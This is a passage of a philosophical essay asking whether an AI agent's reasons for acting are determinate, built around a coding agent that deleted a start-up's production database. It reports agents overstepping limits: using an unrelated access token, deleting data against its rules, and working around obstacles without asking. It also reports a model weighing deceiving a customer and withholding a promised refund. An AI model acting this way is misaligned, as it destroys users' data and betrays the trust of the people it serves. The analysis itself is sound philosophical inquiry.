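# Whether questions about why an AI agent acted have determinate answers

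## What is being asked when someone asks why an AI agent acted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that produces text, also chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. When an agent does something harmful or odd, people ask why, and they usually want the kind of answer a person could give, one that explains the action by the agent's reasons. Philosophers of action have long studied what such answers mean, and what makes them true, when they are about humans. It is much less clear whether "why did it do that?" has a determinate answer when asked about a language model. This matters in practice because companies now let agents work on live systems.

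### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a start-up that makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Most of what the public knows comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

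The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it found that a key or password did not match. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. In nine seconds, the command deleted a storage volume that turned out to hold the production database and its backups. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. Crane told Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*) that Railway later recovered the data from backups it kept elsewhere, within half an hour of its chief executive getting involved.

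After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked, and that its rules forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule it quoted concerns git, a program for tracking versions of code, but the agent extended it to databases. It came closer to giving a motive when it wrote, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". Crane calls the reply a confession and bases much of his story on it, which is why Futurism considered his account not wholly reliable. He does not explain how deleting a volume was supposed to fix a mismatched credential.

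The sequence of deletion, question and apology seen at PocketOS has also occurred elsewhere. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### Causes, justifications and motives

Someone who asks "Why did the agent delete the database?" may want to know what caused the deletion, what would justify it, or what the agent's own reason was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws these distinctions for human action, and they apply to this case with little difficulty.

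Engineers can give the causes without mentioning reasons. The token gave access to PocketOS's entire Railway account, and Railway's API carried out delete commands at once, although its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes both points on Railway's behalf and reports that the API now has the same delay. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, studied the causes experimentally. In one half of their study, small language models worked as agents on nine database systems. The share of trials in which protected rows were permanently lost ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite, though this spread partly reflects how the test was set up. In the other half, a script applied 22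 typical mistakes to four systems without any model. The script's deletions had causes as complete as any agent's, yet nobody would ask for what reason the script made them, so a full causal account can leave the question about an agent's reason unanswered.

Justification depends on normative reasons, which are considerations that in fact count in favour of an action. The credential mismatch was a reason to find the right credential or ask Crane, but nothing counted in favour of deleting the production volume. Some philosophers, called perspectivists, would consider the agent's beliefs before agreeing, because they hold that a reasonable false belief can give someone a reason. On their view, a man who reasonably mistakes a glass of petrol for a gin and tonic has a reason to drink it. Objectivists answer that only facts supply reasons and that ignorance can at most excuse an action. If the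 agent's reply was accurate, the deletion seems unjustified on either view, because an unchecked guess about where a volume belongs is hardly a reasonable belief.

A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which an agent acts, even if it is a bad reason or false. The Encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, and nothing justifies killing her, but her supposed infidelity is still his reason. An explanation that cites such a consideration is called a reason-giving explanation. "To clear the error" is a short one, meaning that the agent acted in light of the consideration that deleting the volume would clear the error. The false claim that the volume belonged only to staging could also have been part of the agent's reason, just as Desdemona's supposed infidelity was part of Othello's.

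Some psychological explanations of an action do not give the agent's reason for it. Othello's jealousy helps to explain the murder, but he does not think his jealousy counts in favour of it. In July 2025, an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes. When its user questioned it, the agent said it had panicked at some empty query results, as Fortune (2025) reported. If a program can panic, panic might cause a deletion, but it does not count in favour of one. The agent's answer, even if true, would therefore be a merely causal explanation.

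Crane's question to his agent was most naturally a request for its motivating reason, the sense of "why" that causes difficulty. People can trace causes through logs and access rights, and they can argue about justification from the facts of the situation, but they need some fact about the agent to identify its motivating reason.

### How a language-model agent produces an action

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, first so that the model predicts the next token in vast amounts of text, and afterwards so that it answers and completes tasks in ways its developers reward. The result is a policy: a mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. The situation consists of everything in the model's input, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the record of earlier steps. The smallest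 action is the production of one more token. Given an input c, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then draws one of them at random in accordance with those probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the procedure. The probability that the model writes a particular passage x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

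Some of this text is a chain-of-thought, which the model writes before it answers or acts and which then forms part of its input. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's testing, reproduces an example that reads like a somewhat unscrupulous person weighing reasons. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, had the model run a simulated vending business, in which it promised a customer a refund of $3.50 and did not pay. In its chain-of-thought, the model noted the promise but objected that "every dollar counts", and considered telling the customer that the payment was on its way. It rejected that idea as dishonest, decided to pay because further emails would cost more than the refund, then reconsidered and leaned towards not paying.

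Other stretches of text are tool calls. The model writes a command in an agreed format, a surrounding program recognises the format and executes the command, and the result goes back into the model's input. The agent that Kaya and colleagues built is about as simple as an agent can be. It is a loop with three tools (run a database statement, list what the database contains, file a report) and a limit of 15 turns. Cursor offers its model far more tools but works the same way. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume was a few lines of text that the model produced token by token, just as it later produced the apology. The command destroyed data because a program executed it.

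A run is one complete sampled sequence of reasoning and actions. Because each token involves a random draw, two runs from the same starting point can diverge, and one may end in a deletion while the other ends in a question to the user. Developers therefore measure how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic, for instance, took conversations in which older models had misbehaved, had Opus 4.6 regenerate the response five times for each, and counted how often the misbehaviour recurred. Nobody has published such a rate for the situation at PocketOS. If the agent deleted the volume in three of every hundred runs, part of the answer to "why did the agent delete the volume instead of asking?" would be that the random draws happened to lead to deletion. Human choices may also involve chance, but in an AI agent the random draw is an explicit step in the software.

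### Where the reason might be found

If a reason-giving explanation of the deletion is true, some fact about the agent makes it true. Philosophers call such a fact a truthmaker. This description of how agents work suggests three places to look for the truthmaker, and each gives a somewhat different account of the PocketOS case.

The obvious place to look for the agent's reason is its chain-of-thought, but Crane published only what the agent wrote after the deletion. Suppose the agent had written beforehand that the staging volume held an outdated credential and that removing it would allow a clean start. We would then call the deletion a blunder, because the agent was trying to clear the credential mismatch and wrongly believed that deleting the volume would affect only staging.

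A less innocent answer might come from the internal computation, the numerical values that the network calculates between reading its input and producing each token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these values represent. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate awareness, during the act, that the action is transgressive. If something similar happened in Opus 4.6, the agent deleted the volume to get the task done while representing the deletion as forbidden. This is conjecture, since the finding concerns a different model. But if it were true, the deletion would be closer to disregard than to a blunder, and an employer would judge a human engineer very differently for one than for the other.

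The remaining candidate is the policy's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions, including conditions that never arise. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the model involved, reports that when testers made tasks on a graphical desktop impossible, the model often worked around the obstacle without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. When the email it was supposed to forward did not exist, it sometimes wrote one itself. The American Bazaar, summarising the same system card, mentions that the model also found and used other users' authentication tokens, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. From this record one would say that the agent deleted the volume because the mismatch stood in the way of its task, and that it tends to remove such obstacles on its own initiative.

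The evidence about the agent's dispositions is mixed. In more than a hundred coding scenarios, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more careful than its predecessor about destructive steps, including wiping data volumes. But *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published later, reports that the agent behaved destructively in 40 to 48% of cases when testers started it off with text they had supplied. These figures describe broad tendencies, which are compatible with many reasons for acting. A narrower disposition would be more informative. If the agent would have left the volume alone when told that it held production data, that supports the explanation that it acted on a mistaken belief, but if it would have deleted the volume anyway, that explanation is wrong.

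### Possible verdicts

For any particular action there are four verdicts one could reach about the agent's reason.

1. There is one true answer. The agent deleted the volume to clear the mismatch, for example, and every rival account of its reason is false.
2. There are several true answers. A person may vacuum early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, to take a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The agent may likewise have acted both to clear the mismatch and to follow what it took to be standard practice.
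3. The agent had no reason. The deletion had causes, as a script's deletion does, but there was no consideration for which the agent did it.
4. No fact settles the matter. Talk of the agent's reasons is in order, but nothing about the agent makes one of the competing explanations true and the others false.

People switch between these verdicts without noticing. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something else, which credits it with a reason. In the next sentence he calls it a next-word predictor doing what such predictors do, which seems to deny that it had one. He also observes that a human who runs a command knows why. He may be right that the agent differs in this respect, but it matters whether the agent has a reason it doesn't know or has no reason at all.

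The public record is not enough to decide among the four for PocketOS. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an unnamed incident that matches this one and notes that the public account did not reconstruct or audit the instructions that reached the agent. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines the case from an insurer's point of view, would rate the evidence more highly if the company had kept matching records of the prompts, the agent's plan and its tool calls. Missing records can explain why the answer is unknown, but they do not show that there is no answer. Whether there is an answer may also depend on how detailed the question is. The facts might rule out that the agent meant to harm PocketOS without settling whether it acted to clear the mismatch or, more generally, to finish its task.

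## What makes a reason-giving explanation true

A reason-giving explanation such as "the agent deleted the volume to clear the mismatch" has the form "the agent did A for reason R". Philosophers disagree about what makes a statement of this form true. They developed their theories for humans, whose thoughts, words and motives are usually consistent enough that all the theories give the same answer. For an AI agent, the choice of theory determines where an investigator has to look.

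### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Most of the modern debate goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson took a reason to be a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The "pro attitude", as he called it, may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. Someone who flips a switch, for example, wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

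Such a pair makes sense of an action only under some descriptions. Suppose that flipping the switch also alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson held that the person has done one thing under two descriptions, but wanting light is a reason for flipping the switch, not for alerting a prowler. Similarly, "to clear the mismatch" might give the agent's reason for deleting what it took to be a staging volume, but it would not give a reason for deleting the company's production database, even though this was the same deletion.

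Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought this kind of sense-making was all there was to a reason-giving explanation. On their view, when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we see the movement as part of a familiar pattern, and the explanation need not cite a cause. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in a paper also called *Reasons for Action*, illustrates the point with someone leaving a room. Many considerations could make leaving intelligible from her point of view, including some that she never noticed and that played no part in her leaving.

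Davidson gives the example of a man who poisons Charles. The man wants to save Charles pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Each desire, together with the belief that poison would satisfy it, makes sense of the poisoning, but he may have acted on only one of them. If he did it because he wanted Charles out of the way, we need to explain this "because", and Davidson could see no explanation except that the desire caused the poisoning. This is causalism, the view that a reason explains an action only if the reason, or the agent's grasp of it, caused the action in the right way.

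Davidson's argument relies on the lack of an alternative, so it is only as strong as the alternatives are weak. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, believes that several anticausalists have since met Davidson's challenge, and defends causalism on other grounds. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if their reasons cause their actions and otherwise looks like a huge coincidence. That may well be right about people in general, but we can't tell from a pattern across many actions which of his two desires moved the man who poisoned Charles.

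Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, distinguishes the claim that reason-giving explanations are causal from the stronger claim that the reason is itself a mental state or event that causes the action. Some causalists accept only the weaker claim. They may say, for instance, that such explanations are causal because they support counterfactuals, which are statements about what the agent would have done if things had been different.

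On the stronger claim, the PocketOS agent deleted the volume to clear the mismatch only if it had something that served as a desire to clear it and something that served as a belief that deletion would do so, and these produced the command. An investigator would look for them in the internal computation. A chain-of-thought could be evidence of such states, or a step by which they produced the command. On the weaker claim, dispositions matter more. An investigator who found that the agent leaves the volume alone whenever there is no mismatch would have gone some way towards establishing the explanation without examining the values computed inside the network.

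Neither version requires a law that connects reasons with actions. Davidson pointed out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover the case, but it may belong to physics or neurology and not mention reasons. For a language model, the law might refer to numerical values. Engineers cannot write a law linking the desire to clear an error with the deletion of volumes, but causalism about AI agents does not require one.

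### Causing an action in the right way

Causalism has a well-known difficulty, which Davidson himself made famous. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His belief and desire caused the loosening and would make sense of it, but he did not loosen his hold for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

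An AI agent could conceivably go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the network represents that deleting the volume would clear the mismatch, and this makes a delete command more probable only because it makes the idea of deletion prominent. Representing that deletion would be a disaster would have had the same effect. The first representation would then have caused the deletion and would appear to justify it, but the agent would not have deleted the volume for that reason.

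Philosophers have tried several ways to say what "in the right way" means. In a case due to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the course laid out in the agent's practical reasoning, from trigger to bullet to wound. This deals with the pig case fairly well but not with the climber, because what goes wrong in his case happens between his thoughts and the movement of his hands. Adding that his belief and desire must first produce a desire to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that further desire might unnerve him as well.

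*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* explains that other causalists replace the belief and desire with a single state of intention or plan. The climber never formed an intention to let go, so his case no longer counts as action. But philosophers have rewritten the example so that the agent does form the intention and is then unnerved by it. The paper also presents Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance as an alternative to causal theories. Frankfurt focused more on whether the agent controls a movement while it is happening than on what came before it. A driver coasting downhill may be doing nothing at the moment, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer. The climber has no such control over his hands. Guidance helps distinguish actions from mere movements, but it doesn't obviously identify which of two reasons a guided action was done for.

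More recently, some causalists have appealed to dispositions; Singh lists Wedgwood, Hyman and Lord in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*. Roughly, their idea is that a belief and desire cause an action in the right way when the action manifests a disposition to do what the belief and desire support. The climber's nervousness is not such a disposition, because it might have loosened his grip even if he had believed that he could save himself only by tightening it.

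Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil argues that this defeatism contains a valuable insight. Hieronymi suspects the obstacle is one of principle. In a later essay, Davidson doubted that anyone could pick out the right causal process without using notions such as evidence and good reason, which go beyond the beliefs and desires the theory started with.

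Causalism can still be useful, since people can often recognise a deviant case without being able to define one. But if the appeal to dispositions is roughly right, a complete record of the computation in one run would not be enough to identify an AI agent's reason. The investigator would also have to know how the command would have changed if the content of the agent's representations had been different.

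### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe was one of the opponents Davidson had in mind. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "why" question about something the speaker did but gives no reason for doing it. Much of Anscombe's work went into isolating this sense without assuming what she wanted to explain.

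She did this partly by describing when the question does not apply. One case is when the agent did not know that she was doing the thing. In Singh's example, a gardener sprays a lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. She can say that she is spraying the lawn to kill the weeds, but if asked why she is spraying grass killer, she can only answer, in effect, that she didn't know she was. The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk people sometimes give when falling asleep, or when the answer merely states a cause or gives evidence. Someone who says he will go for a run and supports this with evidence that he will is making a prediction, not expressing an intention.

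Anscombe also held that agents know what they are doing intentionally without observation. A woman who waves to catch a friend's attention does not infer what she is doing from watching her arm. On Singh's interpretation, her understanding of what she is doing is part of what makes it that action. Her purpose in waving is to get her friend's attention because she understands her waving that way.

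In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which replenishes a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. If they ask why he is pumping, he can say that he is replenishing the supply, and so on up to the poisoning. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares these actions to nested dolls. The man's working sense of how one thing brings about another connects each action to the next.

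This account seems to avoid the problem of the climber because it does not treat the reason as a separate event that causes the action. Anscombe thought that no causal connection could be the right one, because however much we learned about it, we could still ask whether the man had acted for the sake of the end. But Singh mentions an argument by Paul that non-causal theories have their own deviance problem.

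On this account, a reason is what makes sense of an action from the agent's own perspective, so an agent cannot have a reason that is hidden from her. Anscombe denied that a man who did not know why he had acted could have had "a reason, if only he knew it", even if psychoanalysis later persuaded him to accept something as his reason. Singh infers that she would also have to deny that people can be mistaken about their reasons, and expects many readers to find this harder to accept than her rejection of causes. This is a serious problem for the account, because most people think they have at some time deceived themselves about why they did something.

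O'Brien disputes one of Anscombe's arguments in *Actions and questions*, using the example of someone who raises a hand and, when asked why, says "No reason". Anscombe thought the question still applied, just as "How much money is in your pocket?" applies to a person who answers "None". O'Brien replies that "none" is an amount of money, whereas "no reason" corrects the questioner's assumption that there was a reason. If O'Brien is right, an action can be intentional without Anscombe's question applying to it. Both agree that some intentional actions are done for no reason, so proving that an AI agent deleted something intentionally would not prove that it had a reason. Millgram, though sympathetic to Anscombe, doubts that her arguments against treating an intention as a separate mental state will persuade anyone who believes that such a state directs the action and fits it closely.

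On Anscombe's account, an AI agent acted for a reason only if, while acting, it understood what it was doing and saw it as a way of achieving something further. If the PocketOS agent did not know that the volume held production data, the question "Why did you delete our production database?" does not apply, as with the gardener and the grass killer, but "Why did you delete that volume?" may still apply. Of the three candidates, the chain-of-thought fits this account best, provided it expresses the agent's understanding of its action. An internal state that the agent could not describe would not be its reason, however strongly it influenced the deletion. If the agent had to work out its answer by reading the record of its own commands, it would know the answer only by observation, and Anscombe's account requires knowledge without observation.

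### Considerations or mental states

Davidson identified reasons with beliefs and desires. The view that the reasons for which people act are mental states is called psychologism, and many philosophers have turned against it since about 2000. They point out that when Othello wonders what to do, he thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy argued that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that the reason for which someone acts must therefore be the sort of thing that can count in favour of acting. The reason to take an umbrella, for example, is that it is raining, which is a fact about the weather. A person's own beliefs count in favour of acting only in unusual cases. Hieronymi gives the example of a congregation that asks everyone who does not share its beliefs to leave, where a visitor's own beliefs would count in favour of leaving.

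Mistaken beliefs are a problem for this view. In Hieronymi's example, Erin leaves a room because she wrongly thinks that a meeting is over. On Dancy's view, her reason is that the meeting was over, but it is hard to see how something that is not the case can explain why she left. Dancy at first accepted that it could. By 2014, the Encyclopedia reports, he had withdrawn this and said that the fact that the agent acted for that reason explains the action. Alvarez and others say that someone in Erin's position acts for a merely apparent reason. A simpler solution is to separate what Erin took to count in favour of leaving, which was that the meeting was over, from what explains her leaving, which is that she believed it was.

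Freitag (2024) defends psychologism in *Reasons and 'because'* with the example of Mary, who says, "I go to London because John is there." If Mary then learned that John was elsewhere, she would unpack and stay at home. If she had been proposing an explanation of her own behaviour, she would instead keep packing and look for a better explanation. Freitag concludes that Mary is expressing a belief on which her intention rests, not describing a link between John's whereabouts and her journey, and that this belief is her reason. The observation about packing seems right, but opponents of psychologism can accept it. They already agree that Mary must believe John is in London to act on his being there, and they deny only that this makes her belief the reason.

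For AI agents, this dispute affects how to describe a finding more than where to look for one. Suppose researchers discover that a pattern of internal activity caused the deletion. On Dancy's or Alvarez's view, they have not yet stated a reason. They would also have to say what the pattern represented, such as that the volume held an outdated credential, and show that the agent treated this as counting in favour of deletion. Freitag's example suggests checking this by looking at the agent's dispositions. If the agent would drop its plan on learning that the volume held no credential, the plan was probably based on that consideration.

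Some philosophers set a stricter condition. Hyman, for example, holds that people act in the light of a fact only if they know it. By this standard, even if the PocketOS agent had correctly guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, it would not have acted in the light of that fact.

### Settling the question of what to do

In her own theory, Hieronymi tries to keep what is right in Davidson without insisting on causes. A reason, for her, is a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone takes to bear on it. A person who acts for a reason takes certain considerations to settle whether to do something, thereby intends to do it, and carries out that intention. This whole complex fact explains the action. Erin left because she took the end of the meeting to settle whether to leave. She may have had other considerations available, but they did not settle the question, which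 answers Davidson's challenge. The climber case is no longer a problem either, because he never settled whether to let go.

An agent can take a consideration to settle a question without believing that it is a conclusive reason, as long as she treats it as one. Hieronymi says little about what treating it this way involves, and concedes that her theory may look more like an analysis of acting for a reason than an explanation of why anyone acted. She compares it to saying that Erin won a match by earning more points than her opponent. This is hardly informative, but any better explanation of the win has to show how Erin came to earn more points. Similarly, the causes of an action explain it as an action done for a reason only if they amount to the agent's settling the question.

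To apply this to an AI agent, we would have to find the point at which the choice to delete the volume was settled. Anthropic's transcript of the model wavering over a refund at least reads as though the question was still open while the model was writing. If an agent weighed deletion against asking the user, and the command depended on the result, its reason would be in the chain-of-thought. If the deletion was practically certain before the agent wrote anything about it, the internal computation had already settled it.

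Because of the random draw, the agent may delete the volume in only three runs out of a hundred, even though it starts all hundred with exactly the same considerations. One could say that the mismatch settled the question in those three runs, or that chance did. Hieronymi's theory does not decide between these descriptions, since it leaves open what it is to take a consideration to settle a question.

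### The same action, different reasons

These theories can give different answers about the same action. The man who poisoned Charles may sincerely say that he did it to save Charles pain, although he was moved by his wish to have Charles out of the way. A causalist will say that he is mistaken about his reason. On Singh's reading of Anscombe, only the man's own understanding of his action matters, and the hidden wish is at most a mental cause.

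Imagine a better documented version of the PocketOS case. Before issuing the command, the agent writes that it is deleting the volume to remove an outdated credential. Researchers later establish that this sentence did not affect the command, and that the internal state that produced the command represented deletion as the quickest way to finish the task. They also find that the agent would have deleted the volume even if it had learned that it held no credential.

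A causalist who accepts that this state worked in the right way will conclude that the agent deleted the volume to finish the task quickly. A follower of Anscombe can answer that the agent deleted it to remove the credential, if the sentence expresses how the agent understood what it was doing. But she might doubt that a sentence with no influence on the action expresses such an understanding, and then she may find no reason at all. Hieronymi's theory seems to support the causalist's answer, because the sentence did not settle the question. Someone who relies on dispositions alone can rule out removing the credential as the reason, but may be unable to choose between finishing quickly and another reason, such as tidying up unused storage.

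Perhaps some of these answers are compatible. The Encyclopedia describes experiments in which people choose among identical items, tend to pick the one on the right, and then say that it was better than the others. Following a suggestion by Constantine Sandis, we can accept both explanations by saying that a bias towards the right made the item seem better, and that people chose it because it seemed better. But this works only when the hidden cause operates through the stated reason, and in the imagined deletion the stated reason had no effect. The researchers already know what the agent wrote, what its network computed and what it would have done in other circumstances. The causalist and the follower of Anscombe can agree on all of this and still disagree about why the agent deleted the volume.

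## Unknown, multiple and indeterminate answers

A "why" question about an agent can lack a single known answer in four ways, and only one of them means that no fact settles the question. People usually know much less about an agent than the researchers in the imagined deletion did, so their failure to answer a question does not show that it has no answer.

### Four ways to lack a single known answer

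The available evidence may not be enough to establish why someone acted. Suppose a widow sold her house in 1890 for half its value and died without telling anyone why. She may have needed money quickly or wanted to help the buyer, and no letter survives to show which. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations, though she may have had one definite reason.

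An agent may have acted for several reasons at once, like a person who vacuums early both to save time and to annoy a neighbour. Anyone who asks for that person's one reason wrongly assumes that there is only one. An experimenter can look for such combinations in an AI agent by removing one consideration at a time and rerunning the agent.

The terms of the question may be vague. Suppose a man walks into a party, sees eighteen people in a room that comfortably holds fifteen, and leaves. Did he leave because the room was crowded? We may know exactly what he saw and how it led him to leave, and be unsure only whether the room counts as "crowded". We can avoid this problem by saying that he left because there were eighteen people in the room.

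Finally, a question about why an agent acted may be indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles the answer and further evidence cannot help. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives a mild example. Someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. There may be no deeper truth about whether this person believes the card is in the bedroom, on some flat surface, or in a coat pocket. If they go back to fetch it, there may likewise be no truth about whether they did so because it was in the bedroom or only because it was somewhere at home.

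Anyone who claims indeterminacy therefore needs an argument that the whole truth about the agent would leave the question open. A failed investigation is not enough. Philosophers have developed such arguments mostly about meaning and belief, but they also bear on reasons, because saying that someone acted for a reason normally says something about what that person believed.

### Quine's translator

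The best-known argument comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example of a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit", then tests this by saying "Gavagai?" in front of other animals and noting when the speaker agrees. A colleague's translation, "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", will pass the same tests, since a part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is.

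The translators could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the answer helps only if they know that the expression they used in the question means "is the same as" and not "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that no fact makes either "rabbit" or "rabbit part" the correct translation. He still thought translation was possible, because translators have good practical grounds for choosing "rabbit".

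The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Accepting a theory of nature settles what we should say about trees, but two translators who accept the same complete theory can still translate the same speaker differently. Quine also held that the physical facts fix all the facts, so if they leave the choice of translation open, there is nothing further for a translator to discover.

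One can resist Quine's indeterminacy thesis by arguing that he considered too few of the physical facts. He allowed the translator to use only the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour, a restriction that would exclude an AI agent's internal computation. Other critics object that speakers surely know what they mean. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high.

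### Davidson's temperature scales

Davidson became the central figure in causalism by arguing that reasons are causes, and he also accepted much of Quine's thesis. He is a leading source of interpretivism, the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. On his account, an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is largely rational.

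Some choices remain open even to a perfect interpreter. We normally take "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. We could instead take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would be true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and so would every other sentence if we reinterpreted all names and predicates in the same way.

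Davidson, in *What is Present to the Mind*, compared such alternatives to temperature scales. Air at 32° Fahrenheit is also at 0° Celsius, and this does not make temperature unreal. We use numbers to keep track of relations among temperatures, and different sets of numbers do this equally well. In the same way, we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts. Davidson thought the remaining indeterminacy harmless because the alternative schemes record the same facts and do not contradict each other. An interpreter only has to stick to one scheme.

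The comparison with temperature scales works less well for another of Davidson's examples. He often called things green that other people called blue. He accepted that there may be no way to decide whether he was wrong about their colour or used the words a little differently, because an interpreter can compensate for either choice by adjusting the rest of the interpretation. But some of his statements are false on the first account and true on the second, whereas converting Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes whether a statement is true.

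This could matter for an AI agent's reasons. Suppose an agent regularly calls files "temporary" when its users consider them permanent, and it deletes one of these files. We could interpret the agent as acting on a false belief about the file, or as using "temporary" for any file that has not changed in a month, in which case its belief was true. Davidson could say that both interpretations fit everything the agent says and does. Even if so, the user who lost the file wanted to know whether the agent had made a factual mistake.

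Davidson acknowledged a different limit to his analogy. People can agree on the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they must already interpret one another to agree on what their sentences mean.

### Dennett's rival patterns

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Davidson had understated indeterminacy. In his view, ascribing beliefs and desires means adopting the "intentional stance", which is predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The beliefs are real if they belong to a real pattern in its behaviour. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) illustrates this with black and white dots printed in regular bars and partly obscured by random errors. One observer may use a simple description of the pattern and accept many exceptions, while another uses a complicated description with fewer. Both can make money by betting on the next dot.

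Dennett then imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can count this as one of the exceptions his interpretation allows for, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the years, the two interpretations may predict her behaviour equally well. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact that makes one of them the correct description of what Ella really believes. He calls Davidson's analogy with temperature scales flawed, because using a different scale never changes the prediction of tomorrow's weather.

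He thinks some interpretations are better than others. An interpretation is weak if defending it requires supposing that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then explaining why she would think so.

One might reply that a close look at Ella's last moments would show that Brown was right. Dennett grants that the evidence from those moments would favour Brown, but says the interpreters could have found such details earlier only by describing the mechanism instead of her beliefs and desires. A causalist has no reason to avoid describing the mechanism, since a causalist wants to know how the decision came about. This matters in practice for AI agents, because developers can in principle record every value the network computes.

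Davidson gives another answer in a companion essay, *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, where he points out that nobody can predict an action from beliefs and desires without some further psychological theory. Two people who ascribe the same attitudes to Ella might make different predictions, so different predictions do not prove that the ascriptions conflict. He concludes that Dennett has given no reason to deny that there are objective grounds for choosing between conflicting hypotheses. Dennett's example does make it plausible that two good interpretations could differ on something important, but Ella is invented, and the example doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

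### Lewis's question about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis poses the problem in a way that suits AI agents well. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history, the particles that compose him and how his states depend causally on one another. Lewis asks how far these physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, rather than how we could discover them. He assumes that where this determination ends, "there indeterminacy begins".

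Lewis proposes six constraints on an acceptable interpretation:

- It should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, allowing for his evidence and training.
- These should give him good reasons for what he does.
- He should count as a truthful speaker.
- The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
- His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
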